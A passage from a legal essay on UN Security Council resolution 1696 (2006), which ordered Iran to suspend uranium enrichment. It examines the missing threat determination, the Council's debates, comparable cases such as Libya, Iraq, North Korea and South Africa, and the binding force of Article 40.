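The order might have had another legal basis even without the Council finding a threat to the peace. Spies and Burroughs noted that Article 25 obliges states to carry out the Council's decisions and does not mention threats. Similarly, the majority in the International Court of Justice's 1971 opinion on Namibia saw no reason to confine Article 25 to decisions under Chapter VII. This argument is harder to make because the Council chose to cite Chapter VII. Iran could also invoke Article 2(7), which protects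 domestic matters.

### How the word "threat" left the draft

The negotiations explain the Council's silence better than either legal theory does. According to Security Council Report's *May 2006 Monthly Forecast* (2006), in late April 2006 France, the United Kingdom and the United States wanted a resolution that defined Iran's nuclear activities as a threat under Chapter VII and made the suspension mandatory. They feared that Iran would reach a point of no return, as North Korea might already have done, and wanted preventive measures "sooner rather than later". Russia thought sanctions were premature without better proof that Iran had violated the NPT. It also wanted to avoid any language that might by itself provide a legal basis for using force.

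Russia had reason to worry about how others might later use the Council's words. In 2003 the United States and the United Kingdom had cited old Council resolutions to justify invading Iraq. In April 2006 American newspapers reported plans for military action against Iran, while Washington said it was committed to diplomacy but kept its military options open.

When the Council negotiated its presidential statement in March, some members already wanted the text to call Iran's programme a threat. They settled on what a Security Council Report forecast called "words containing an inference in that regard". The forecast suggested that careful drafting could do the same for a binding resolution. The British and French draft of May still cited Article 39 and referred to the threat presented by Iran's programme. By July both references had been removed, the one to Article 39 reportedly at Russia's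 request. Spies and Burroughs called the result a sort of bridge between Chapter VI and Chapter VII.

Some caution is needed because the members negotiated in private. When Cullis was asked for evidence that Russia and China had threatened a veto over the wording, he replied that this was widely believed but that no record of the consultations was available. The public speeches are consistent with that belief. At the December meeting on sanctions, recorded by the UN Security Council (2006), Russia's representative again stressed that the measures fell under Article 41 and did not involve the use of force.

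Nico Krisch, who wrote on Chapter VII for a leading commentary on the Charter, saw the Iran resolutions as evidence of a new practice. As Cullis summarised his view, Russia and China were trying to reserve express determinations for resolutions that authorise force, so that sanctions could go ahead without one. The Charter does not make this distinction, since Articles 41 and 42 both depend on Article 39. But the practice let states that feared another Iraq war vote for pressure on Iran.

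Cullis objected that reading an implied finding into such a text is bad faith, because it credits Russia and China with a statement they had refused to make. Butt thought Russia and China were the ones acting in bad faith, because if they believed there was no threat, they should not have agreed to act under a chapter that deals only with such threats. I put more weight on Butt's point, since both governments voted for a text that cited Article 40 and announced future sanctions, and both later voted for those sanctions.

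An implied finding is therefore probably the better legal reading, but it makes resolution 1696 a limited precedent. A drafter can cite the resolution to show that the Council may order a halt without expressly finding a threat to the peace. The resolution is much weaker support for the claim that unresolved inspection questions are in themselves such a threat, because the members deliberately avoided agreeing on that.

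### What the members said the problem was

The Council voted on 31 July at the start of a 65-minute meeting. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *5500th meeting* (2006), nine of the fifteen members spoke, and only the United States described Iran's conduct as a threat to peace. Its ambassador, John Bolton, treated Iran's "pursuit of nuclear weapons" as an established fact and called the resolution a response to Iran's "nuclear weapons programme".

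The British ambassador, Emyr Jones Parry, made a more careful case that did not depend on proof of a weapons programme. He argued that Iran had a history of concealment and that important questions remained unanswered, including some about possible military work. Continued enrichment, even for research, would teach Iran how to make material for a bomb. He said that, given the concern about Iran's ambitions, this was "not a risk that we can afford to take".

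Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, described the suspension as an interim measure to help the IAEA resolve outstanding questions and restore trust. China's representative, Liu Zhenmin, blamed the deadlock on a lack of trust "among the main parties involved", which spread the responsibility beyond Iran. France complained that Iran had shown no willingness to discuss the offer six governments had made on 6 June. Tanzania voted in favour "essentially because it precludes the use of force". Argentina and Japan spoke mainly about diplomacy, and Argentina based its vote on the text's reaffirmation of the right to peaceful nuclear energy.

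Qatar voted against the resolution, but its ambassador called the demand for assurances legitimate and pointed out that his country lay no more than 200 kilometres from the Iranian reactors. He objected to the timing because war was under way in Lebanon and Iran had asked for about three more weeks, until 22 August, to answer the offer. Qatar saw no harm in waiting to learn Iran's real intentions.

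Iran's ambassador, Javad Zarif, spoke last. He had asked to speak before the vote, as he had in March, and the members had refused both times. He denied that the programme posed any threat and cited more than 2,000 inspector-days of scrutiny over three years. He said the IAEA was also unable to rule out undeclared activities in 45 other countries, 14 of them European. Two of the resolution's three sponsors were nuclear powers that did not face the same scrutiny, and the third, Germany, was in the same position as Iran.

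Zarif also attacked the Council's record in judging threats. In 1951 Britain brought the Council a draft resolution that treated Iran's nationalisation of its oil industry as a danger to peace. When Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, the Council took a week to adopt any resolution and nearly two years to call for a withdrawal. These examples gave Iran a reason to doubt that the Council used the word "threat" consistently, though they left the IAEA's questions about centrifuges unanswered.

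The speeches suggest at least two threats that the Council might have implicitly found. Bolton described an existing weapons programme, which the IAEA had not found. Jones Parry, for Britain, described a combination of dangerous technology, a record of concealment and unanswered questions, which was close to the IAEA Board's reasoning in September 2005. Most of the fourteen governments that voted in favour could have accepted the British account, but they did not put it in the resolution.

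### The limits on the Council's discretion

Courts have rarely had to decide whether the Council was right to find a threat. The fullest statement on the question comes from the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb whom the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried for war crimes. Tadić argued that the Council had no power to create the tribunal. The tribunal's Appeals Chamber rejected his challenge in October 1995, but held that nothing in the text or spirit of the Charter leaves the Council unbound by law, or *legibus solutus* (paragraph 28). It called a threat to the peace "more of a political concept" than an act of aggression, and added that the Council's discretion must stay, at the very least, within the Charter's purposes and principles (paragraph 29).

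That limit is loose. The first purpose in Article 1 is to take collective measures "for the prevention and removal of threats to the peace", which helps a Council that wants to act early. But a threat that the Council can still prevent does not yet exist, and Article 39 requires one that does. The judges did not need to resolve this conflict, because Yugoslavia had been at war for years when the Council created the tribunal, and nobody could seriously deny that there was a threat.

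Two dissenting judges proposed stricter tests in the Namibia case of 1971, which concerned South Africa's refusal to leave the territory after the UN ended its mandate there. Gerald Fitzmaurice accepted that the Council may act to preserve peace so long as the threat "is not a mere figment or pretext". He warned that it is all too easy to present any bitter controversy as a latent threat when the danger is too remote. André Gros wrote that a possible "distant repercussion" on peace was not enough to turn the Council into a world government. Their opinions are not binding, but they help distinguish the complaint that the Council is dishonestly using a threat as a pretext from the complaint that the evidence shows only a remote danger.

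Iran had an argument on both points. It suspected that some permanent members wanted the resolution as a step towards confrontation, and the Council's refusal to wait until 22 August, when Iran had promised to reply, strengthened that suspicion. The resolution gave Iran until 31 August to comply, nine days after that date, so the Council gained little by voting in July. But Russia and China voted in favour even though they did not want a confrontation with Iran, so it is hard to believe that the resolution was purely a pretext. Iran's better objection was that any threat was remote. Spies and Burroughs cited the IAEA, independent experts and the director of US intelligence for the view that Iran was several years from being able to make the uranium for a single weapon, and probably at least a decade from a deliverable arsenal.

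An older precedent would have helped Iran more. In 1946 Poland asked the Council to act against Francisco Franco's government in Spain. A sub-committee found that the regime was a potential menace to international peace but not an existing threat under Article 39, partly because Spain was not about to attack anyone. The same reasoning would probably have left Iran under Chapter VI, where the Council could only make recommendations. But Coffey concedes that the distinction has weakened. The Council became far more willing to use Chapter VII after the Cold War, and in 1992 it treated Libya's failure to renounce terrorism and hand over two bombing suspects as a threat, more than three years after the bombing.

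A state that challenges the Council also starts at a disadvantage. In its 1962 *Certain Expenses* opinion, on whether members had to pay for peacekeeping, the International Court of Justice presumed that UN action is valid if it can fairly be called appropriate to one of the organisation's purposes. This presumption supports an implied finding of a threat in 2006, because such a finding would make the resolution lawful. The presumption can be rebutted, and Coffey argues that Iran's case does so. No court has ruled on the point, and Iran had no way to take the Council to court.

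None of these authorities requires proof of hostile intent. Fitzmaurice's test of pretext concerns the motives of the Council, not those of the accused state. The Spanish sub-committee came closest to requiring it, but it considered Spain's plans as evidence of how immediate the danger was. The Council could therefore find a threat in Iran's programme without showing that Iran had decided to build a bomb. It would still need facts showing that the danger was real, and good evidence of intent would make a remote danger seem more immediate.

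The legal limits are so loose that the practical limits are political. The National (2026) notes that the Council met repeatedly during the conflict between Iran, Israel and the United States in 2025 and 2026, and reached different outcomes at different stages.

### ElBaradei's objection, and the case for acting early

Mohamed ElBaradei, who headed the IAEA, the agency whose reports the Council had relied on, later wrote in his memoirs that resolution 1696 was "of dubious legality" and a misuse of Chapter VII. He noted that there was no proof of a weapons programme and that enrichment for peaceful purposes was legal under the NPT, and he thought it a stretch to call a laboratory-scale cascade a threat to international peace. In the weeks after the vote, Iran had 164 centrifuges and fed uranium into them only occasionally. Even on a generous estimate of their performance, they would have had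 to run continuously for more than a decade to make enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb.

ElBaradei also thought the order to suspend enrichment was illogical. If Iran had a secret weapons programme, stopping the declared pilot plant at Natanz, which inspectors could visit, would not affect it. In his view, the agency should have kept looking for hidden enrichment and weapons work. He thought the focus on Natanz showed that the governments behind the resolution had decided what Iran intended to do in the future.

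The comparison with other crises made matters worse. North Korea had left the NPT, yet American diplomats were talking to it directly. That summer, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan telephoned ElBaradei and remarked bitterly that the Council had considered Iran's laboratory work a threat to peace but not the war in Lebanon.

ElBaradei is persuasive about the cascade itself, but the Council was concerned with "the Iranian nuclear programme", which included the much larger commercial plant under construction at Natanz. The pilot cascade mattered because engineers could learn from it how to keep centrifuges running together. They could then use that knowledge in a hidden plant, and no later order could undo what they had learned. This was Jones Parry's argument for including research in the ban. It answers much of the charge of illogic, because a halt at Natanz could slow the people who might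 one day run a secret plant, even though it could not reveal one.

If the Council had to wait until Iran had enough material for a weapon, a suspension would come too late to be of much use, and the Council could only accept the result or use force. A pause burdens the state less and can prevent more when the programme is smaller. Since prevention is one of the Charter's purposes and none of the legal tests requires an imminent attack, the Council was entitled to act before the danger was close.

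That entitlement needs some limit, or it would cover every country with enrichment centrifuges. In 2006 Brazil opened its first commercial-scale enrichment plant without an Additional Protocol, and the IAEA could not rule out undeclared activities in Brazil either. "Proliferation risks" could therefore describe Brazil as well as Iran. The Council could have excluded Brazil by putting the Board's fuller reasoning in the resolution, including Iran's record of concealment. Russia might have refused to vote for that text, but Iran would have had a clearer case to answer.

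## Other cases of acting before intent or harm was proved

The Council had already singled out one state's capability as a threat. In 1977 South Africa's government was fighting its own black majority and attacking neighbouring states, and it was close to having a nuclear bomb. In resolution 418, the Council unanimously determined that "the acquisition by South Africa of arms and related material" was a threat to international peace and security, "having regard to the policies and acts" of its government. Most countries buy arms, but the Council treated South Africa's purchases differently because of its government's conduct.

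The Council formally determined only that South Africa's acquisition of arms was a threat to peace, though in the preamble it called the country's policies and acts "fraught with danger". Four days earlier, France, the United Kingdom and the United States had vetoed stronger drafts. Later accounts often describe the threat more broadly. According to EBSCO's *United Nations Imposes an Arms Embargo on South Africa*, the Council cited the threat that apartheid posed to peace, and Al-Jbori writes that it found South Africa's policies to be a threat.

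The embargo required all states to stop selling South Africa arms or licensing their manufacture, and barred them from helping it develop nuclear weapons. The Council was "gravely concerned" that South Africa was on the verge of producing nuclear weapons but did not order it to stop. EBSCO notes that the country was already largely self-sufficient in arms, which limited the embargo's immediate effect. The Council's concern proved correct, but its order to suppliers did not prevent South Africa from building six nuclear bombs, which it dismantled by its own choice around 1990.

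This determination was only partly preventive. The repression and the attacks had already happened, but the Council also had to judge what South Africa would do with more weapons, and it inferred that from the government's record.

### Libya and the burden of proof

Bombs destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, in December 1988 and a French one over Niger in September 1989, killing 440 people. Investigators suspected Libyan agents, but no court had convicted anyone when the UN Security Council adopted resolution 731 in January 1992. In it, the Council urged Libya to respond to requests from the United States, the United Kingdom and France, including one to hand over two Lockerbie suspects. Libya offered to try the men itself.

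On 31 March the Council made the request binding in resolution 748 (1992), which determined that Libya's failure to demonstrate "by concrete actions its renunciation of terrorism", and in particular its failure to respond to the earlier requests, was a threat to international peace and security. The Council did not have to prove that Libya was planning another attack, because it had put the burden on Libya to show that it had changed. No other resolution comes as close to the IAEA Board's reasoning against Iran in 2005.

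The resolution required Libya to comply with the requests and end all support for terrorist groups. All other states had to ban flights to and from Libya, stop selling it arms and reduce the staff of Libyan diplomatic missions. Ten members voted in favour, one more than the minimum, and five abstained, including China and India. Libya had meanwhile asked the International Court of Justice to protect its right, under a 1971 treaty on aviation crimes, to prosecute the suspects at home. Two weeks after the vote, the court declined to issue an interim order, reasoning that Libya's duty to obey the Council appeared to prevail over the treaty. Reed later made the same argument about Iran's rights under the NPT.

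The Libyan government could satisfy part of the order by handing over two named suspects. The order also required it to renounce terrorism "by concrete actions", but there was no obvious point at which it would have done enough. The sanctions were to last until the Council decided that Libya had complied. Libya surrendered the suspects in April 1999, and the Council suspended the sanctions. Scottish judges convicted one man and acquitted the other in 2001. The Council lifted the sanctions in September 2003, after Libya had accepted responsibility for its officials' actions and agreed to pay compensation.

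Libya is therefore a good precedent for shifting the burden of proof, but a weaker one for doing so before any harm has occurred. The Council was responding to two mass murders and had specific suspects. Iran's case involved no comparable crime, and no single act would have answered the inspectors' questions.

### Iraq's duty to account for its weapons

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Security Council found a breach of the peace, so it could use Chapter VII without predicting Iraq's plans. After the war, in resolution 687 (1991), the Council also considered Iraq's future conduct, citing "the need to be assured of Iraq's peaceful intentions" in light of the invasion. It expressed concern about reports that Iraq had tried to acquire materials for a nuclear weapons programme, and about the threat that weapons of mass destruction posed to the region.

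Iraq had fifteen days to declare its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 km and anything it could use to make a nuclear weapon. Inspectors would then check the declarations, search other sites and supervise the destruction or removal of what they found. Iraq had to accept these terms to obtain a formal ceasefire, and it could not freely export oil until the Council agreed that Iraq had completed the required disarmament. Twelve Council members voted for these terms, Cuba voted against, and Ecuador and Yemen abstained.

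Iraq handed over many weapons but destroyed others in 1991 without inspectors present, which later made it very difficult for Iraq to prove that they were gone. UNMOVIC (2005), the inspection commission that took over in 1999, reported that the secret destruction had eliminated physical evidence about VX, a nerve agent, and left serious uncertainty about how much Iraq had made. In March 2003, days before the American-led invasion, VX was still on UNMOVIC's list of unresolved tasks.

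Iraq's government had also given inspectors reasons not to believe it. For four years it denied having a biological weapons programme. By 1998, according to the Arms Control Association, it had failed to account for thousands of chemical warheads that it said it had used, lost or destroyed. In 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had managed the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had hidden Scud-type missiles but said it had destroyed them by late 1991. The inspectors could not verify this, and the admission made them more suspicious of what Iraq told them. American investigators later found no evidence that Iraq had kept any of those missiles.

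In November 2002, the Security Council voted 15 to 0 to adopt resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply. The Council recognised that Iraq's non-compliance and the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles posed a threat. It decided that Iraq was in "material breach" of its obligations, demanded a complete declaration within 30 days and gave inspectors the right to enter any site, including presidential palaces. False statements or omissions in the declaration, together with a failure to cooperate, would be a further breach.

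The Council mainly cited missing disclosures, obstructed inspections and the absence of inspectors since December 1998. It did not assert that Iraq still had stockpiles. Some governments went further. Vice President Dick Cheney had said in August 2002 that there was "no doubt" Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. The United States, the United Kingdom and their allies invaded in March 2003 without another resolution.

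The Iraq Survey Group, with about 1,750 staff, visited some 1,200 suspected sites after the invasion. It found no stockpiles, as Senator Carl Levin emphasised at the hearing published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Report of the Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence* (2005). In the key findings of *Regime Strategic Intent*, the group concluded that Iraq's capability had been "essentially destroyed in 1991" but that Saddam wanted to recreate it once sanctions ended. There was no written plan, and the group inferred his intention largely from interviews with former officials, many of whom were in custody and worried about prosecution.

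According to the Congressional Research Service (2004), the United States was mostly wrong about Iraq's weapons but probably right about Saddam's intentions. This is surprising because intent is usually harder to establish. One explanation is that Saddam used uncertainty about his weapons to deter his neighbours. A government may therefore leave an inspector's question unanswered because the doubt is useful, even when it has nothing to hide. Charles Duelfer, who led the search for the weapons, told senators that even some of Saddam's closest advisers were unsure whether they existed. He also warned against reading much into missing documents, since Saddam often gave guidance on sensitive matters without written orders.

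Iraq shows the danger of treating an unanswered question as proof of a hidden weapon, but it also gives some support for early restrictions. Duelfer found that Iraq's ability to make a nuclear weapon "decayed steadily" during twelve years of sanctions and inspections, because such a programme needs thousands of experts and a large physical plant. Iraq could more easily have revived a biological programme, which needed perhaps a couple of dozen experts. If the Council suspends a peaceful programme by mistake, engineers lose time and money but can restart the machines later, whereas nobody could undo the 2003 invasion after the search found no stockpiles.

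UNMOVIC warned that its authority to go anywhere and inspect anything was unlikely to be a model for other inspections, because the Council had granted it after a military conflict. The Council ended the commission's mandate in June 2007, noting testimonials that all of Iraq's known weapons of mass destruction were harmless, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Terminates Weapons Inspectors' Mandate in Iraq by Vote of 14-0-1* (2007).

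### North Korea before and after its first test

The case that began most like Iran's was North Korea's in 1993. IAEA measurements suggested the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. It refused to let inspectors into two suspected waste sites, and in March it announced it would leave the NPT. The IAEA Board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Council.

The Council's response, resolution 825, was much milder than its order to Iran. On 11 May 1993 the Council called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and honour its safeguards agreement. Thirteen members voted in favour, and China and Pakistan abstained. Paulus and Müller (2006) pointed out in *Security Council Resolution 1718 on North Korea's Nuclear Test* that the resolution did not refer to Chapter VII. It also did not determine that there was a threat to the peace.

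This restraint had mixed results. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, and in October 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium facilities, which it did for about eight years. The agreement collapsed in 2002 amid American accusations that North Korea had a secret enrichment programme, and in January 2003 North Korea again announced its withdrawal. The Council received another report from the IAEA and did not act on it.

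On 9 October 2006 North Korea announced that it had tested a nuclear weapon. Five days later the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1718, in which it determined that there was "a clear threat to international peace and security". Acting under Chapter VII, it ordered North Korea to suspend its missile programme and abandon its nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programmes. It also required all states to stop supplying North Korea with major weapons, related technology and luxury goods.

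Paulus and Müller noticed a change in how the Council gave orders. In 1991 it had required Iraq to "accept", "undertake" or "agree" to the terms, as if Iraq still had to consent. In 2006 it told North Korea directly what to do. It also required North Korea to behave as though it were still an NPT member without nuclear weapons. The treaty allows members to leave, but the Council made this order under Chapter VII, so it bound North Korea whether or not it had left the treaty.

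Some lawyers object that an order to permanently give up a programme settles a dispute, and that the Charter leaves settlement to recommendations under Chapter VI. Paulus and Müller reply that the order addressed a concrete crisis and aimed to prevent a regional arms race. The objection would have less force against the July 2006 order that Iran suspend enrichment, because a suspension leaves the final settlement open.

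The Council made its clearest threat determination on a nuclear programme after North Korea's first nuclear test, when the best opportunity for prevention had passed. North Korea conducted five more tests by 2017. A test makes it much easier for the Council to agree that there is a threat, but by then the state has a weapon it can use to resist the Council's orders.

In July 2006, after North Korea launched several ballistic missiles, the Security Council reaffirmed in resolution 1695 that the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons is a threat to international peace and security. The Council did not cite Chapter VII, and Paulus and Müller concluded that it had not made the determination that Article 39 requires. Sixteen days later, in the Iran resolution, the Council cited Chapter VII but left out the word "threat". On Paulus and Müller's reading, a general statement that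 proliferation is a threat is not a finding about a particular state, so someone defending the Iran order cannot supply its missing determination just by quoting such a statement from another resolution.

### Threats without a hostile state

The Council has also acted on dangers that did not come from a particular government. The broadest example is resolution 1540, which it adopted unanimously under Chapter VII in April 2004. Investigators had recently exposed the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan's network, which had supplied Iran's centrifuge technology and also sold to Libya and North Korea. The Council called proliferation a threat and was particularly concerned that terrorists and other non-state actors might acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

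The resolution required every state to outlaw such acquisition and to control weapons-related materials. The Council did not have to identify a group about to build a bomb. Terrorists had already used chemical and biological agents, as when the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. But no terrorist group was known to have a nuclear weapon, so the determination was preventive at least for the nuclear danger.

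Resolution 1540 has no expiry date and does not depend on a particular crisis, which led critics to object that the Council was legislating for the world. Governments could accept it more easily because it applied to all states and mainly restricted private actors. The Council stated that nothing in the resolution should conflict with or alter rights and obligations under the NPT. The resolution is a strong precedent for general duties to control a dangerous technology, but it did not require any government to suspend its own lawful programme.

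In September 2014 the Council unanimously determined in resolution 2177 that the "unprecedented extent" of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security. The virus had killed more than 2,500 people there, and the presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had asked for help. The Council called on governments to send medical staff and supplies and to lift travel restrictions that were isolating the affected countries.

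The Council did not cite Chapter VII in its Ebola resolution, and it gave no binding orders. The resolution shows that a threat need not involve hostile intent, or even human design. But the outbreak was already killing people, so it is not a precedent for acting before harm. In July 2020, the Council used the more cautious language of Chapter VI, describing the COVID-19 pandemic as "likely to endanger" international peace and security.

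### Where the Council did not act

The Syrian case shows that an IAEA referral does not guarantee a response from the Council, even when the suspected breach is serious. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria. The Syrian government cleared the site, said the building had been a non-nuclear military facility and allowed inspectors to visit only once. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. On 9 June the IAEA Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to find Syria in non-compliance and report it to the Council. Russia and China voted against.

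The Council discussed the matter in private that July and took no action. An undeclared reactor was arguably a graver breach than the small experiments that Iran had admitted. But the suspected reactor at Dair Alzour was gone, so ordering a halt there could not reduce the danger. Syria was also descending into civil war, and Russia was protecting its government. Iran's centrifuges were still running when the Council considered its case in 2006, so even reluctant members had something specific to ask Iran to stop.

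In September 2013, during Syria's civil war, the Council determined in resolution 2118 that the use of chemical weapons in Syria was a threat to international peace and security, and ordered the government to give them up. It invoked Article 25 of the Charter without saying that it was acting under Chapter VII. Al-Jbori's claim that the Council never agreed that Syria met the Article 39 threshold is therefore too broad. By the time the Council acted, a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people, and Russia and the United States had agreed on a disarmament plan.

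Butt finds a wider inconsistency in how the Council treats nuclear programmes. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT and all built nuclear weapons, while the Council sanctioned Iran, a member that had none. Butt argues that the Council seems to wait for an IAEA referral, which is less likely for states outside the treaty because their safeguards are weaker. Cullis replied that the Council could legally act without one, but the Council's practice partly supports Butt's complaint. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, the Council demanded that they stop testing but did not invoke Chapter VII or impose sanctions. North Korea is a partial exception, since the Council sanctioned it after it had announced its withdrawal from the treaty, but the IAEA had already reported it to the Council twice.

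The Council has been especially reluctant to take on dangers that most of the world's economies contribute to. In December 2021 Ireland and Niger proposed a resolution that would have made the security risks of climate change a central part of the UN's conflict-prevention work. The draft did not invoke Chapter VII or require anyone to cut emissions. More than 110 states co-sponsored it and twelve Council members voted in favour, but Russia vetoed it. India also voted against, and China abstained.

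Russia and India argued that climate change belonged in the UN's climate negotiations, where every country has a seat. They feared the Council would gain a continuing role in economic and development policy. The Ebola resolution had raised no such fear, because it concerned a single outbreak and the affected governments wanted help. Climate change was already causing harm in 2021, so lack of evidence does not explain why the climate draft failed and the Ebola draft passed.

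### How Iran compares

In the table, "proof of intent" means evidence of what the target planned to do next. Past violence can suggest such plans but does not prove them.

| Case | Proof of intent | Explicit threat wording | Addressee | Binding measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 418 (1977) | Inferred from past attacks and repression | Acquisition of arms | All states | Arms embargo |
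| Iraq, 687 (1991) | Inferred from the invasion of Kuwait | Weapons of mass destruction in the region | Iraq and all states | Disarmament, inspections and sanctions |
| Libya, 748 (1992) | Inferred from suspected bombings | Failure to show renunciation of terrorism | Libya and all states | Compliance with requests; air and arms bans |
| North Korea, 825 (1993) | No | None | North Korea | None |
| Iraq, 1441 (2002) | No | Non-compliance and proliferation | Iraq | Full declaration and inspections |
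| Non-state actors, 1540 (2004) | General evidence about terrorist groups | Proliferation | All states | National laws and controls |
| Iran, 1696 (2006) | No | None; "proliferation risks" | Iran | Suspension of enrichment |
| North Korea, 1718 (2006) | Announced nuclear test | "Clear threat" | North Korea and all states | Disarmament and sanctions |
| Syria referral (2011) | No | No resolution | None | None |
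| Ebola, 2177 (2014) | Not applicable | Extent of the outbreak | Mainly all states | None |
| Climate draft (2021) | Not applicable | None adopted | None | None |

Iran's case was factually closest to North Korea's in 1993, since both began with nuclear material that inspectors could not account for. Like Libya, Iran had to restore confidence, and like Iraq, it had to explain its past work. But Iran had not just invaded a neighbour, as Iraq had, and the Council's case against it did not involve a bombing, as the case against Libya did. The suspension was also much narrower than the disarmament that the Council imposed on Iraq and later on North Korea.

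None of the other cases combines a binding order to halt a programme with as little prior harm as in Iran's case and no explicit threat wording. A drafter facing a similar case could find better wording in the South African and Libyan resolutions. The Council could determine that a specified activity is a threat "having regard to" a documented record of concealment, and name the actions it expects from the state. The Libyan case suggests choosing actions as easy to verify as the surrender of two suspects.

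## Making the suspension binding under Article 40

In paragraph 2 of resolution 1696, the Council "demands" that Iran suspend all enrichment-related and reprocessing activities, including research and development, and assigns the IAEA to verify the suspension. The Council chose weaker verbs for nearly all of the resolution's nine other operative paragraphs (the numbered ones after the preamble).

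### What the resolution required of Iran

| Paragraph | Verb | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calls upon | Iran to take the steps the IAEA Board listed in February 2006 |
| 2 | Demands | That Iran suspend enrichment-related and reprocessing work, with IAEA verification |
| 3 | Expresses the conviction | That suspension and full compliance would help a negotiated solution |
| 4 | Endorses | The six governments' offer of June 2006 |
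| 5 | Calls upon | All states to prevent transfers that could help Iran's enrichment, reprocessing or ballistic missile work |
| 6 | Calls upon | Iran to follow the Additional Protocol and meet the IAEA's requests for openness |
| 7 | Requests | A report from the IAEA's Director General by 31 August |
| 8 | Expresses its intention | To adopt measures under Article 41 if Iran has not complied by then |
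| 9 | Confirms | That no such measures will be necessary if Iran complies |
| 10 | Decides | To keep the matter on the Council's agenda |

The word "decides", the Council's usual verb for an order, appears in the text only in the routine closing line. Spies and Burroughs thought it appeared nowhere, and found that striking.

In the first paragraph, the Council called upon Iran to take all of the Board's steps, including the suspension, ratifying the Additional Protocol and reconsidering the heavy-water reactor at Arak, but in the second it demanded only the suspension. The last line of the preamble fits this reading, since it gives the Council's purpose as "to make mandatory the suspension required by the IAEA". That phrase also implies that the suspension had not been mandatory before. As Spies and Burroughs noted, the Board had written only that it "deems it necessary".

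The Council therefore bound Iran to the suspension but not to the additional inspections. In the spring of 2006 the IAEA had warned that safeguards obligations and confidence-building measures are "different, distinct and not interchangeable", a passage that Spies and Burroughs quoted against the resolution. A suspension is a confidence-building measure and could not resolve the questions about Iran's past purchases. To resolve them, inspectors needed documents, interviews and access, for which the Council used only the words "calls upon".

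Spies and Burroughs also noticed that an earlier version had demanded a halt to construction of the reactor at Arak, which they considered at least as large a proliferation risk as enrichment. They found it suspicious that the Council had kept only the demand Iran had said it would never accept. The members probably left the Arak demand out in July to make agreement easier. Enrichment was more urgent, since Iran was already running centrifuges while the reactor was years from operating, but urgency does not easily explain why the Council added heavy-water work to the order in December, when the reactor was still unfinished.

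Strictly, Iran's duty to suspend enrichment began on the day of the vote, because paragraph 2 of the resolution contains no date. The headline of the United Nations' *Security Council Demands Iran Suspend Uranium Enrichment by 31 August* (2006) presents 31 August as the deadline for suspension, but that was the date the Director General's report was due. The Council intended to turn to sanctions if Iran had not complied by then, so the month was a grace period before any consequences. Iran did not suspend enrichment, and the IAEA reported this on 31 August.

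### Why the Council chose Article 40

Article 40 suited both the United States, which wanted a binding order, and Russia, which feared that the order would become a pretext for force. The article belongs to Chapter VII, so the American and British governments could treat the demand as an obligation. Its measures are interim, so Russia could present the suspension as a temporary aid to the IAEA's inquiry. Because those measures do not affect the parties' rights, governments that valued the NPT's promise of peaceful nuclear energy could vote for the suspension without denying that Iran had a right to enrich.

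The United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace* lists troop withdrawals, ceasefires and access for humanitarian aid as typical measures under Article 40. These all concern armed conflict, so ordering a country at peace to switch off centrifuges was a new use of the article.

Article 40 is meant to "prevent an aggravation of the situation", and whether the order served that purpose depends on what "the situation" refers to. If it was the growth of Iran's enrichment capacity, a halt would clearly have helped. Spies and Burroughs meant the diplomatic dispute, which they expected the resolution to make worse. Iran's foreign ministry had warned that if the Council adopted any resolution, Iran would leave the June offer "off the agenda". Supporters of the order could answer that Iran might have used the talks to gain time, since it was expanding its centrifuge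 work while it considered the offer.

### Whether the demand bound Iran

Iran had argued that neither the IAEA nor another state was entitled to stop its nuclear energy programme. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) wrote that resolution 1696 undermined the legal basis for Iran's resistance. That is true only if the Council can give orders under Article 40, which the Charter leaves unclear. Article 40 lets the Council "call upon" the parties, a phrase that normally signals a request. Article 39 says the Council decides on measures under Articles 41 and 42, but does not mention Article 40.

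The argument that Article 40 measures can be binding rests mostly on the Council's practice since 1947, which Wood and Sthoeger's *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force* (2022) sets out. Michael Wood was the British Foreign Office's principal legal adviser until early 2006, so he was close to the Iran dispute, but anyone can check his examples against the public record.

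In August 1947 the Council called on the Netherlands and the new Indonesian republic to stop fighting and settle their dispute. Australia's draft had cited Articles 39 and 40, but the adopted text cited neither. The United States argued that the resolution came under Article 40 and was therefore binding. Belgium and others denied that it came under Article 40, implicitly accepting that a measure under that article would bind.

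The Council was more direct in July 1948, when it cited Article 40 and "ordered" a ceasefire in Palestine, giving the parties in Jerusalem 24 hours to stop fighting. It later reminded the parties to the conflict of their obligations, and in November it required them to negotiate an armistice as "a further provisional measure".

In July 1987 the Council used Article 40 to demand that Iran and Iraq cease fire and withdraw to their own territory. Iraq accepted that the resolution was binding. Iran refused to accept the resolution, but its complaint was that the text was biased. The Council cited Article 40 again in August 1990 when it demanded that Iraq leave Kuwait, and members including France, Canada and China treated that demand as an obligation.

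Wood and Sthoeger add that the words "call upon" do not settle whether a measure is binding. In 1966 the Council used them to authorise Britain to stop by force tankers carrying oil for Rhodesia, whose white minority government had declared independence. They also report the argument that Article 40 would be redundant if it allowed only recommendations, because the Council can already make those under Chapter VI.

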